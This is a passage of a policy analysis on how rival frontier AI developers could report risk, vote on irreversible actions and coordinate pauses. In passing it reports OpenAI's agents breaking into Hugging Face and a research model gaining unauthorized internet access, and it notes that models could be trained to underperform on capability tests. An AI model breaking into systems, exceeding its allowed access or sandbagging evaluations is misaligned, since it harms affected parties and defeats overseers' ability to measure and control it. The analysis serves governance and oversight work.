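| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for the fine | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |
| Protects whistleblowers | Yes, in risk-related jobs | Not in this act |

Neither ban is limited to public statements, so both would probably cover a sealed report to four rivals. That makes the bans useful against an owner that understates the risk of its own model. A laggard that exaggerates the risk of a rival's model breaks neither ban, though it might break some other law.

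The fines are weak even against an owner. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company subject to it, and 1% of the value of a $100 million launch. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's amendment cut its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that California's bill also started at $10 million, and that legislators later added the exception for good faith.

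It is also hard to prove that a reported probability is false. If an owner reports 6% and a catastrophe follows, the owner may still have believed the figure. A prosecutor would need internal documents with a different one. California's law helps a little. A developer may remove trade secrets from the documents it has to publish, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The group could ask for the same summary, since a developer that told the state one thing and its rivals another would have trouble claiming it had acted in good faith.

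When a developer's framework is ambiguous, the developer and outsiders can disagree about whether it was followed. Fortune (2026) reports a case from February 2026 in which the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. A joint procedure would have the same problem if it let each developer define its own terms.

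States can also use broader laws. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under unfair competition and public nuisance laws over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. According to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major lab has identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. But if a state with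 subpoena powers struggles to get the evidence, four competitors without those powers should not expect to get it by asking.

The law may become stricter. Two days after the suit, the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

Meanwhile, the developers could agree on a larger penalty by contract. Each developer would deposit a bond and lose it if the evaluator found that the developer had withheld or altered evidence. If a lie is worth $100 million to a developer and the evaluator would catch it half the time, the bond has to exceed $200 million to deter it. The penalty should depend on the evidence rather than the risk estimate, because an evaluator can establish that a test result was missing but can hardly establish that a developer didn't believe its own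 estimate of 6%.

Any penalty for false statements also gives companies a reason to say as little as possible. The group should therefore refuse a project if the model's owner doesn't submit a report. It should not refuse one because a rival hasn't submitted a report, since rivals could then block projects by not answering.

### Employees who know the real figure

A company can't easily send a false report without some of its staff knowing. If ten people know and each has an independent 5% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. The unilateralist's curse follows from the same arithmetic, but here it helps the group.

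California's law forbids frontier developers to silence or punish certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update their directors every quarter on the complaints it receives, withholding each complaint from any director accused in it.

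The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. Tech Policy Press objects that this leaves out contractors, consultants, external auditors and staff in other roles. Some of the excluded employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law. Coverage also depends on how much computing power a company has used, which outsiders often do not know. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found that in January 2026 OpenAI was the only company publicly known to count as a large frontier developer, though others have probably qualified since.

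The law protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but it does not mention rival developers or an evaluator working for them. This is the most serious gap for a joint procedure. An employee who knew that the company had told the other four developers 6% instead of 20% could safely tell the state, but the vote might be over before the state acted. The five developers could close this gap by promising in their agreement not to enforce confidentiality terms against anyone, including contractors, who takes such a concern to the common evaluator. Some of these people will be mistaken, so a complaint should lead the evaluator to re-examine the evidence but should not block the project by itself.

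## Choosing a voting rule: majority, supermajority or veto

After checking the evidence, the five developers still have to decide what to do. They can average their risk estimates or vote yes or no. Voting loses some information, since a developer that is almost certain counts the same as one that is barely persuaded, but it prevents any developer from swinging the result by reporting an extreme number. The developers also have to choose how many approvals an action needs: three (a simple majority), four (a supermajority), or all five, which gives each of them a veto.

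### How often each rule goes wrong

In the running example, each developer votes yes if its own estimate of the action's value is above zero. It therefore votes for a harmful action worth −1 with probability *p* = 0.159, and for a good action worth +1 with probability 0.841. If the errors are independent, the chance that exactly *j* of the five approve the harmful action is

P(*j*) = 5! / (*j*! (5 − *j*)!) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(5 − *j*).

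This gives 2.8% for exactly three approvals, 0.27% for four and 0.01% for five. A majority rule approves the action in all three cases, or 3.1% of the time. The same calculation for the good action gives the rate of false refusals.

| Approvals needed | Harmful action goes ahead | Good action is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One (anyone can act) | 58% | 0.01% |
| Three (majority) | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Four | 0.28% | 18% |
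| Five (unanimity) | 0.01% | 58% |

A majority vote removes most of the unilateralist's curse. Each extra approval required beyond a majority cuts false approvals by a factor of more than ten, but blocks many more good actions.

The choice of rule depends on how much worse a false approval is than a false refusal. A majority rule and a four-of-five rule give different results only when the vote is 3–2 in favour, which happens for 15% of good actions and 2.8% of harmful ones. If good and harmful proposals are equally common, a 3–2 vote is therefore 5.3 times as likely to concern a good action as a harmful one, and the four-of-five rule is better only if a false approval is more than 5.3 times as bad as a false refusal. Unanimity differs from four of five only on a 4–1 vote, which is 149 times as likely for a good action, so giving every member a veto is better than four of five only if a false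 approval is at least about 150 times as bad.

These break-even points depend on the share of proposals that are harmful. If only one in ten were harmful, the break-even points would rise ninefold, to about 48 and 1,300. But the share will probably be higher under a procedure that covers only irreversible, dangerous steps.

### Shared errors favour stricter rules

The developers' errors are unlikely to be independent. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, give a formula for the error rates of any such rule when voters share part of their error. With a correlation of 0.5, it produces these results for the five developers:

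| Approvals needed | Harmful action goes ahead | Good action is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Four | 4.7% | 21% |
| Five | 1.5% | 41% |

When developers' errors are correlated, unanimity lets through about 150 times as many harmful actions as it does when errors are independent. Yet a false approval doesn't have to be as bad, relative to a false refusal, for a stricter rule to be worthwhile. Four of five beats a majority once a false approval is 1.8 times as bad as a false refusal, and unanimity beats four of five at about 6 times. Three or four approvals are weaker evidence that an action is good when developers make the same mistakes, so a cautious group should require more of them.

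Shared errors could be a growing problem if developers use AI models to help judge risk. Li and Hai collected about 174,000 yes-or-no judgements from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. The errors of open-weight models from different families had a correlation of nearly 0.6. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading companies' models in forecasting, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Using more accurate models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they shared more of their errors.

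The group can benefit from choosing its rule carefully even if it doesn't know the correlation exactly. In Li and Hai's tests, setting the threshold according to how serious each of the two errors is reduced losses by about 13% compared with always using a majority. Also accounting for correlation increased the reduction to 16%.

They also describe a case in which unanimous approval can be weaker evidence for a proposal than a split vote. This can happen when voters' errors are more closely correlated for harmful proposals than for good ones, as they could be if the most dangerous models were also the best at fooling a common test.

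### Voting against your own evidence

The classic argument for majority voting is a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose voters judge independently and each has the same probability of being right, above one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that the majority is then more likely to be right in a larger group (comparing only odd-sized groups), and that its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. In the example, a single developer is right 84% of the time, a majority of three 93%, and a majority of five 97%.

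The entry also explains that this is too optimistic when voters share evidence, because a very large group is then only about as reliable as that evidence. If the evidence misleads most voters, a majority does worse than a single voter, as happened with the flawed common test described earlier.

Condorcet also assumed that people vote as they believe. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that voting this way can be irrational under unanimity, even when everyone wants the same outcome. They wrote about juries, where conviction needs every vote, but the argument also applies to a group in which approval needs every vote.

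Suppose each of five developers has favourable or unfavourable evidence, which is right 84% of the time, and all of them consider a false approval ten times as bad as a false refusal. Under unanimity, a developer's vote changes the outcome only if the other four all approve. If those four are voting honestly and the fifth has unfavourable evidence, there are four favourable findings and one unfavourable, which makes the action 149 times as likely to be good as harmful. This is well above the ten-to-one ratio needed to justify approval, so the fifth developer should vote yes despite its own evidence.

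If everyone did this, a yes vote would mean nothing, so the stable outcome is again to act this way only some of the time. Developers with unfavourable evidence vote yes about 20% of the time, and the error rates are as follows:

| | Harmful action goes ahead | Good action is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, honest votes | 0.01% | 58% |
| Unanimity, strategic votes | 0.35% | 49% |
| Four of five, honest votes | 0.28% | 18% |

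Strategic voting makes unanimity worse than four of five on both counts. Enlarging the group doesn't help. With ten developers, the harmful action would go ahead 0.55% of the time. Under four of five, honest voting is stable at this ratio of losses. In this model, each rule encourages honesty for exactly the range of these ratios in which it is the best rule, so if a group chooses too strict a rule, its members also vote less honestly.

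### Objections and experiments

One objection is that real people don't reason like this, or would rather vote sincerely than calculate. The Stanford entry notes that the preference for sincerity can easily outweigh strategic motives in a large electorate, where one vote almost never matters. This is less reassuring for five companies, because if the others vote honestly on a good action under unanimity, a developer's vote decides the outcome half the time.

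A better objection is that jurors talk before they vote and can fail to reach a verdict. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) added each feature to the model separately. If a split jury leads to a mistrial, a single vote can matter both when everyone else wants to convict and when everyone else wants to acquit, so a juror can no longer assume that the others all saw evidence of guilt. Coughlan found general conditions under which honest voting is stable with either feature, and under those conditions unanimity produces the fewest harmful errors. For the five developers, the equivalent of a mistrial would be a further round of testing whenever they disagreed.

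The value of discussion depends on whether the members want the same thing. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, showed that unanimity supports full sharing of information only if everyone knows that the members' preferences are identical. Rival developers don't meet that condition. Gerardi and Yariv (2007), in *Deliberative voting*, found that once jurors can deliberate, every rule except unanimity allows the same set of outcomes. The choice between requiring three votes and four may therefore matter less after a frank discussion than the binomial figures suggest. If members can prove what they know, the results can become more favourable to unanimity, which is another reason to give the group raw evidence before it votes.

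Laboratory experiments provide more support for the theory's claim that people vote strategically than for its predictions about verdicts. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) found that many people voted against their own evidence under unanimity. But their juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what the theory predicted. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* used larger juries and again found strategic voting, though generally less than predicted. In *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, Li and Suzuki (2015) found that people also vote strategically when they aren't told the probabilities, a situation closer to the developers' own.

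A majority rule with a separate veto may solve part of the problem. Each member can vote yes, vote no or veto, and an action passes if most members vote yes and nobody vetoes it. A member with mild doubts can then vote no without blocking the action, so it has less reason to hide those doubts. *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, by Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, reports experiments in which this rule did better than plain unanimity, although the way the researchers presented the veto seemed to affect how people used it.

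None of this deals with a member that vetoes for its own advantage. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) simulated several parties voting on changes to a decision model they shared. A two-of-three majority passed a change that harmed the third party. Under unanimity, a party with noisy data blocked the correct change in 32 of 200 trials. The conflicts disappeared when a veto stood only if an independent test house remeasured the disputed cases and confirmed the problem. However, this was bound to work because the simulated test house never made the mistakes that a real evaluator sometimes would.

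Four approvals plus a limited veto of this kind is probably the best default for the five developers. The calculation would favour unanimity if the correlation were 0.5 and a false approval were ten times as bad as a false refusal. But that result depends on the voters being honest, and under unanimity a single rival that always votes no would block every good action. If four approvals were enough, half of good actions would still pass. The limited veto would let a single developer stop an action if the evaluator could confirm the danger that developer had found.

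### A veto under pressure: India and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinate their controls on nuclear exports and decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. The group formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. A rule it adopted in 1992 effectively shut India out of nuclear trade because India kept part of its nuclear programme closed to international inspectors. The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* describes how the United States won an exemption for India in September 2008, after a three-year campaign.

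Six governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group raised objections to the proposed exemption for India in August, and almost half the group proposed about 50 amendments in all, according to the peace organisation WILPF (2008). In September many members still wanted the exemption to end if India tested another weapon. The US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, lobbied foreign officials by phone during the talks. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest. They agreed after the text was changed slightly and India repeated its pledge not to test. China had reportedly encouraged the holdouts, but its delegation stayed away on the last day, after a reported call between the American and Chinese presidents (Pacific Forum, 2019). The group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records that the members adopted the decision by consensus.

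If 45 governments had voted honestly and independently, each as accurate as one of the five developers, at least one would have blocked even a good proposal more than 99.9% of the time. Instead, the holdouts gave way, and one diplomat told Reuters that many had felt pressured by the Americans. People still disagree about whether the exemption was a mistake, but a veto protects a group only if its members can withstand pressure not to use it. A small AI developer that rents computing power from a larger member might find a veto just as hard to use. A four-of-five rule helps a little, because blocking takes two members, who can share the pressure. The developers could also vote by secret ballot, with the evaluator announcing only the result.

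Consensus also made the decision hard to reverse. Several governments said the exemption would lapse if India tested a weapon, but the text provides only for consultations. The Arms Control Association points out that a single member could block an attempt to cut off trade.

### Who votes, and with how many votes

A developer that proposes an action has already decided in favour of it. If it votes on its own proposal, only the other four developers' votes are in doubt, which changes the error rates.

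| Approvals needed, counting the proposer's | Harmful action goes ahead | Good action is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 12% | 1.4% |
| Four | 1.4% | 12% |
| Five | 0.06% | 50% |

A simple majority of five developers is a much weaker requirement than it looks, because the proposer votes for its own action and needs to persuade only two of its four rivals. The developers could instead exclude the proposer from the vote and require three of the other four to agree, which has the same effect as requiring four of five votes with the proposer included.

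Independent evaluators or governments could vote too. Adding two voters as accurate as the developers would cut a majority's error rate from 3.1% to 1.5%, but if the two were right only 60% of the time, the rate would rise to 4.5%. An evaluator is probably more useful deciding whether a model has failed a test than voting on whether the benefits justify the risk. Governments have a different claim to a vote, because they represent people who would suffer the harm. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among only those able to act may also be biased towards acting, because it leaves out anyone who thought the capability too dangerous to develop.

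A developer that is able to take an irreversible action should get a vote on it only after agreeing to be bound by the result. Suppose five countries can each carry out a risky climate project, and one wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. That country would influence the others without accepting any limit on itself.

Equal votes are the simplest arrangement, but large members may not accept them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses international rules for AI chips and suggests that states could have different numbers of votes. It predicts that any major state would insist on enough votes to block new rules alone, for fear that the others would unite against it. If the developers allocated votes by revenue and required 80% for approval, any company with more than a fifth of the revenue would have a veto and the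 rest might not. Weighting votes by accuracy makes more sense in theory. If errors are independent, a voter that is right 95% of the time should get about 1.8 times the weight of one that is right 84% of the time. But nobody yet knows which developer judges catastrophic risks best, so there is little basis for unequal weights.

The agreement should give the number of approvals needed for each possible size of the group. A rule stated only as "80%" requires four votes out of five, but if one developer leaves, it requires the votes of all four that remain.

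### Silence, deadlines and repeat votes

In a group of five, the treatment of a missing vote can matter as much as the formal threshold. China's absence, for example, counted as consent. If one developer doesn't answer and the action still needs four approvals, each of the other four has a veto, and together they block half of good actions. If silence counts as a yes, only three of those four need to approve, and the harmful action goes ahead 1.4% of the time instead of 0.28%. A reasonable compromise is to set a deadline, after which the evaluator casts any missing vote. The irreversible action should wait until the vote is complete.

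A refusal should last until there is something new to consider, such as a repaired safeguard or a different test. If it expired after six months and the action could then go ahead, a developer could get past any objection by waiting. Unlimited repeat votes are also risky. If the developers made independent errors each time, a harmful action proposed four times would pass at least once in 12% of cases under a majority rule and 1.1% under a four-of-five rule. In practice, many errors would carry over from one vote to the next, so repeat votes would add less risk than this, but the proposer should still have to show new evidence.

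A block that rests on one member's veto should end sooner. The group could give that member a month to name a test and the evaluator a fixed time to run it. If the test found nothing, the ordinary vote would stand.

Approvals of continuing activities, such as using a model inside a company, should expire unless the members renew them. Otherwise the group could end up, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did, needing a large majority to stop something that had become dangerous. The rules might reasonably let two members suspend an approval while the evaluator investigates. An expiry date does not help once a developer has published a model's weights.

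### Developers outside the group

A sixth developer that stays outside and trusts its own judgement would take the harmful action 16% of the time, however carefully the other five vote. That is still much lower than the 65% chance that at least one would take it if all six acted alone. But recruiting the sixth developer would reduce the risk far more than requiring five approvals instead of four.

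Membership should be open to any frontier developer that accepts the rules. Members should have to give notice before they leave, because otherwise a developer that lost a vote could resign the next day and take the action anyway. Antitrust law determines whether competitors may hold a veto over each other, and it could also limit what members can do to a developer that refuses to join.

Members who have no power over outsiders can still tell them how they voted. Suppose a well-meaning outsider has favourable evidence of its own, then learns that the five members voted 4–1 against the same action. If the errors are independent and the members voted honestly, the action is 28 times as likely to be harmful as good, and the outsider should hold back. The announcement would do little to stop a company that cared mainly about getting ahead. If the vote concerned a dangerous discovery, announcing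 it could also show outsiders that there was something to find.

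## Agreements among developers to delay or pause

Besides voting on individual proposals, developers can agree in advance to pause together if a particular warning sign appears. This suits dangers that build up through many small steps, with no single step to vote on, such as those from letting AI do AI research. But it is harder to tell whether a company has paused its work than whether it has published a model, and a company that secretly continues gains a lead over the others.

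### How coordinated pausing would work

The most developed design is *Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, restricts access to similar models and delays related research.
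3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work.
4. Researchers study the dangerous ability and develop safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Most of the benefit comes from the other developers pausing too. Suppose again that an action has a true value of −1 and that any of the five developers can take it. A shared test flags 80% of such actions, and its mistakes are unrelated to the developers' own. The chance that somebody takes the action depends on how many developers stop when the test flags it:

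| Who stops after a failed test | Harmful action goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 58% |
| One developer | 51% |
| Four developers | 24% |
| All five | 12% |

A single holdout doubles the risk compared with full participation. These figures hold only while the pause lasts. Developers who learn nothing and then go back to deciding separately have only postponed the 58% risk. But if research during the pause halves the typical error in their estimates, the risk falls to 11% even without a further agreement. The end of a pause should therefore depend on what researchers have learned, not only on a date.

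Stopping everyone also makes false alarms more disruptive. Suppose each of the five developers submits two safe models a year, and the test wrongly fails 10% of safe models. The chance that at least one false alarm stops all five during the year is then 65%. Requiring a second, independent test to confirm each failure would cut this to about 10%. But if each test catches 80% of dangerous models, only 64% of them would fail both, and the harmful action would go ahead 21% of the time instead of 12%. It would be better for everyone to stop briefly after one failure while the evaluator works out why the model failed. A false alarm might then delay developers by days instead of months.

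The developers would also have to agree on what counts as similar work. If one company's model fails a test because it can help to design a virus, a rival's model trained on the same biology papers may soon fail too, even if it is built quite differently. The simplest solution is to let any developer continue if its own model passes the same test, and to repeat the test at set points during training.

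### Four versions and their weaknesses

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to set up the scheme:

| Version | Why developers would pause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Nobody has promised anything |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | High antitrust risk, and rivals have to punish each other |
| Mutual auditor | They all hire the same auditor, which can require a pause | Developers may leave for a more lenient auditor |
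| Legal requirement | A law requires the tests and the pauses | It needs new legislation and stops at the border |

Public pressure alone has a poor record of getting developers to pause. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called on all labs to pause training runs for six months. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that tens of thousands of people signed it but no lab paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow. The public also can't see a model that a company supplies privately to a few clients.

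A contract gives each developer a promise to rely on, but US courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to restrict output. A lawsuit already alleges an unlawful pact to slow down. Felstead notes that the commitments, verification and penalties that make a pause effective are also good evidence that the competitors had an agreement. Developers might be reluctant to enforce such a contract, because suing a rival would draw attention to it.

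Using a common auditor is somewhat easier to defend, because each developer signs a separate contract with the auditor. But one company's failed test still holds back another company's products. Auditing is also a profitable business, so stricter auditors could lose clients to more lenient ones. An auditor that orders a client to stop also risks a claim for lost profits. The contracts should rule out such claims when the auditor acts in good faith and prevent developers from changing auditors during a pause.

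Alaga and Schuett prefer a common auditor or a legal requirement. A legal requirement would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. However, Felstead considers action by Congress the least likely solution in the near term.

### The proposals of 2026

In June 2026 the research institute of Anthropic, a leading developer, published *When AI builds itself*, an essay about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. The essay argues that the world should have the option to slow or briefly pause frontier development so that safety research and institutions can catch up.

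The essay's conditions would require several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same circumstances, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. The labs would also need to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This statement is weaker than a promise, but companies rarely say publicly that they would hold back their main product.

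On July 28, employees of several frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down now, and it commits no company to anything. The signatories, 1,171 at one count, included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording and that he had discussed the need for a slower pace with White House officials.

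The letter's signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, according to a count quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that used staff numbers from LinkedIn. The modest request probably helped to attract them, because people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or whether it was time to act. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, objected that the wording hid how serious the danger was.

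One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. The lead sponsors of three state AI laws soon asked for something similar. In a letter released through the New York State Assembly (2026) on September 4, they urged the labs to work together and said a coordinated slowdown was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

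Amodei published a plan eight days later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that two things had changed his mind: AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because current models are advanced enough for researchers to learn from their failures. The plan has three steps:

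1. Each frontier company gives embedded outside evaluators access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes later promises easier to check but does not slow anything down. Amodei also said that pacing did not mean halting model training.

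The other companies replied the same day. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right", and Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, supported the direction but said the details needed work. None of the three specified how much a company would slow down or what would make it do so.

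On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Better internal controls could make a later pause easier to check, but they do not require one company to stop when another finds a danger.

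On November 30, Anthropic gave the first concrete numbers for a delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a five-part law, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and announced that Anthropic would start following parts of it alone. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

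Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day waiting period hopelessly inadequate. In Häggström's hypothetical, six more generations of Claude are enough to reach dangerous levels of capability, so the waiting periods add up to only 12 weeks. The real delay would be even shorter, because researchers could keep using older models. The rule has some value as a trial, because it will show whether a company can keep a new model out of its own research, but it would do little to slow a dangerous acceleration.

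The November essay also opposes pausing more strongly than the June essay. Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, though slowing it was necessary. Under a joint procedure, companies that all support "pacing" could still disagree about whether a failed test should ever stop all of them.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The developers already have an industry body that could pass on news of a failed test. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum supports safety research and publishes guidance on good practice. In 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models.

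This roughly covers the part of coordinated pausing in which other developers learn of a danger. But the Forum is not a regulator and can't order a member to delay a model. To run a pause, it would need members to give it that power by contract, which would bring back the antitrust problem. The Forum also depends on the companies it would have to restrain, so an outside evaluator would be a better judge of whether a model had failed.

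### Could a company simply stop alone?

A company that thinks development is moving too fast can slow down without anyone's permission. On the night Amodei's essay was published in September, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to do so without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, the proposal was either an election-season trick or a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race when it called for a slowdown.

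The usual objection to one developer pausing alone is that it only changes who leads. Anthropic made this argument in June, and added that everyone could be less safe if a slowdown let the least cautious developers catch up. The running example partly supports the objection, because the risk falls only from 58% to 51% when one of five developers stops.

But that calculation assumes all five can already take the dangerous step. If only the leader can take it, and its rivals are three months behind, pausing alone delays the danger by up to three months, or perhaps longer if the rivals were learning from its published models. A lone pause is therefore useful for about as long as the lead lasts, and after that a joint pause is needed.

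Amodei applies the same reasoning to countries. According to Berkowitz, he argued that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. The AI Futures Project puts that lead at about four to eight months in raw capability, but estimates that China would need roughly a year to catch up if American development halted, because Chinese companies would have less to copy.

OpenAI has twice paused work to address problems of its own, without making either pause depend on a rival stopping. Axios reported that it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning on August 18. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, which covered training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited internet access. These pauses are poor evidence that a company would give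 up months of progress for the sake of society, since OpenAI itself had much to gain from bringing its models under control.

A company that acts alone may also persuade others to copy it. Amodei says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This "race to the top" raises fewer antitrust problems because the companies make no agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that by competing to lead, Anthropic also pushes its rivals to develop AI faster. Recruitment is probably better at spreading cheap practices than long delays, which lose a company customers.

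Developers could avoid the risk of stopping first by making their commitments conditional. Each of the five would deposit a signed commitment with the evaluator, and none would take effect until all five had arrived. This would make a pause easier to start, but it would not prevent a company from breaking its commitment later.

### What to limit, and how a breach would show

A pause carries a large risk of cheating even if each developer is fairly reliable. If each of the five developers has an independent 5% chance of breaking the pause, there is a 23% chance that at least one will. Anthropic says a breach could be hard to detect because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and the same computers also do harmless work. It adds that a developer that secretly continues may take the lead. Countries have built ways to verify arms treaties, but it took them decades.

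How a breach would come to light depends on what the developers agree to limit:

| What the agreement limits | How a breach would show | How a developer could evade the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for research and training | Computer records that don't match customers' use | Have customers produce training data and send it back |
| Release dates | The public sees the release | Supply clients privately, or use the model internally |
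| Measured capability | An auditor tests an internal model above the limit | Train the model to do badly on the test |
| Models used for AI research | Activity logs show a newer model doing research | Describe the research as something else |

The AI Futures Project suggests limiting how much computing power companies use to make models more capable by reserving shares for other uses. Companies might have to use 70% to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. Requiring them to use 100% to serve customers would amount to a pause, because they could not train new frontier models.

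Auditors would have to measure these shares accurately. If a developer passed off 5% of its computing power as customer use, it could double the share it used for capabilities from 5% to 10%. An auditor whose measurements were accurate only to within five percentage points might miss this. To prevent evasion, the AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data.

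Safety research would also be hard to tell apart from capabilities work, so the proposal requires companies to publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. A developer that used this share to improve its products would give those improvements to its rivals. But full publication could make the research less useful, because companies would avoid running experiments on their most valuable code. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a safety share of about 5%, allow some exceptions and raise the share if the arrangement worked.

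A limit on release dates is the easiest to check but has no effect on models inside the company. It is better suited to the publication of weights, where the release is itself the dangerous step. However, detecting a prohibited release would come too late to help, so the agreement would have to deter it with a penalty.

A limit on measured capability is closer to what the developers care about. The AI Futures Project suggests an index that combines many test results, preferably including private tests that companies can't prepare for. A model trained to hide its ability could still pass. To catch this, evaluators could train the model further on the tested tasks to see whether its score jumps, and search the company's records for signs that someone trained it to underperform. Honest companies can also exceed the limit by accident, since they find out how capable a model is only after training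 it. The agreement should treat a promptly reported accident differently from a concealed one.

The AI Futures Project also proposed the nine-month rule for models used in AI research, which is about 20 times as long as Anthropic's 14 days. The rule has the advantage of slowing development most when AI is speeding up research fastest. People who doubt that AI will speed up research may accept the rule because they expect it to slow development little. Companies would also probably release a model to the public before using it to build its successor, so outsiders would have time to notice problems. Limits on computing power mostly gain time earlier, when models are less capable and there is less to learn from them.

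Developers could instead limit the risk itself, using estimates from several outside assessors. Unlike the other limits, this would reward a company for switching to a slower but safer method. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a limit of about 1% existential risk per company per month. If five companies each ran that risk and the risks were independent, the chance of disaster within a year would be about 45%. The project admits that 1% is enormously high, but expects that even this limit would be hard to meet during very rapid progress. A company would breach the limit if the assessors' estimate of its risk was too high, so companies would put pressure on the assessors, and a hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked.

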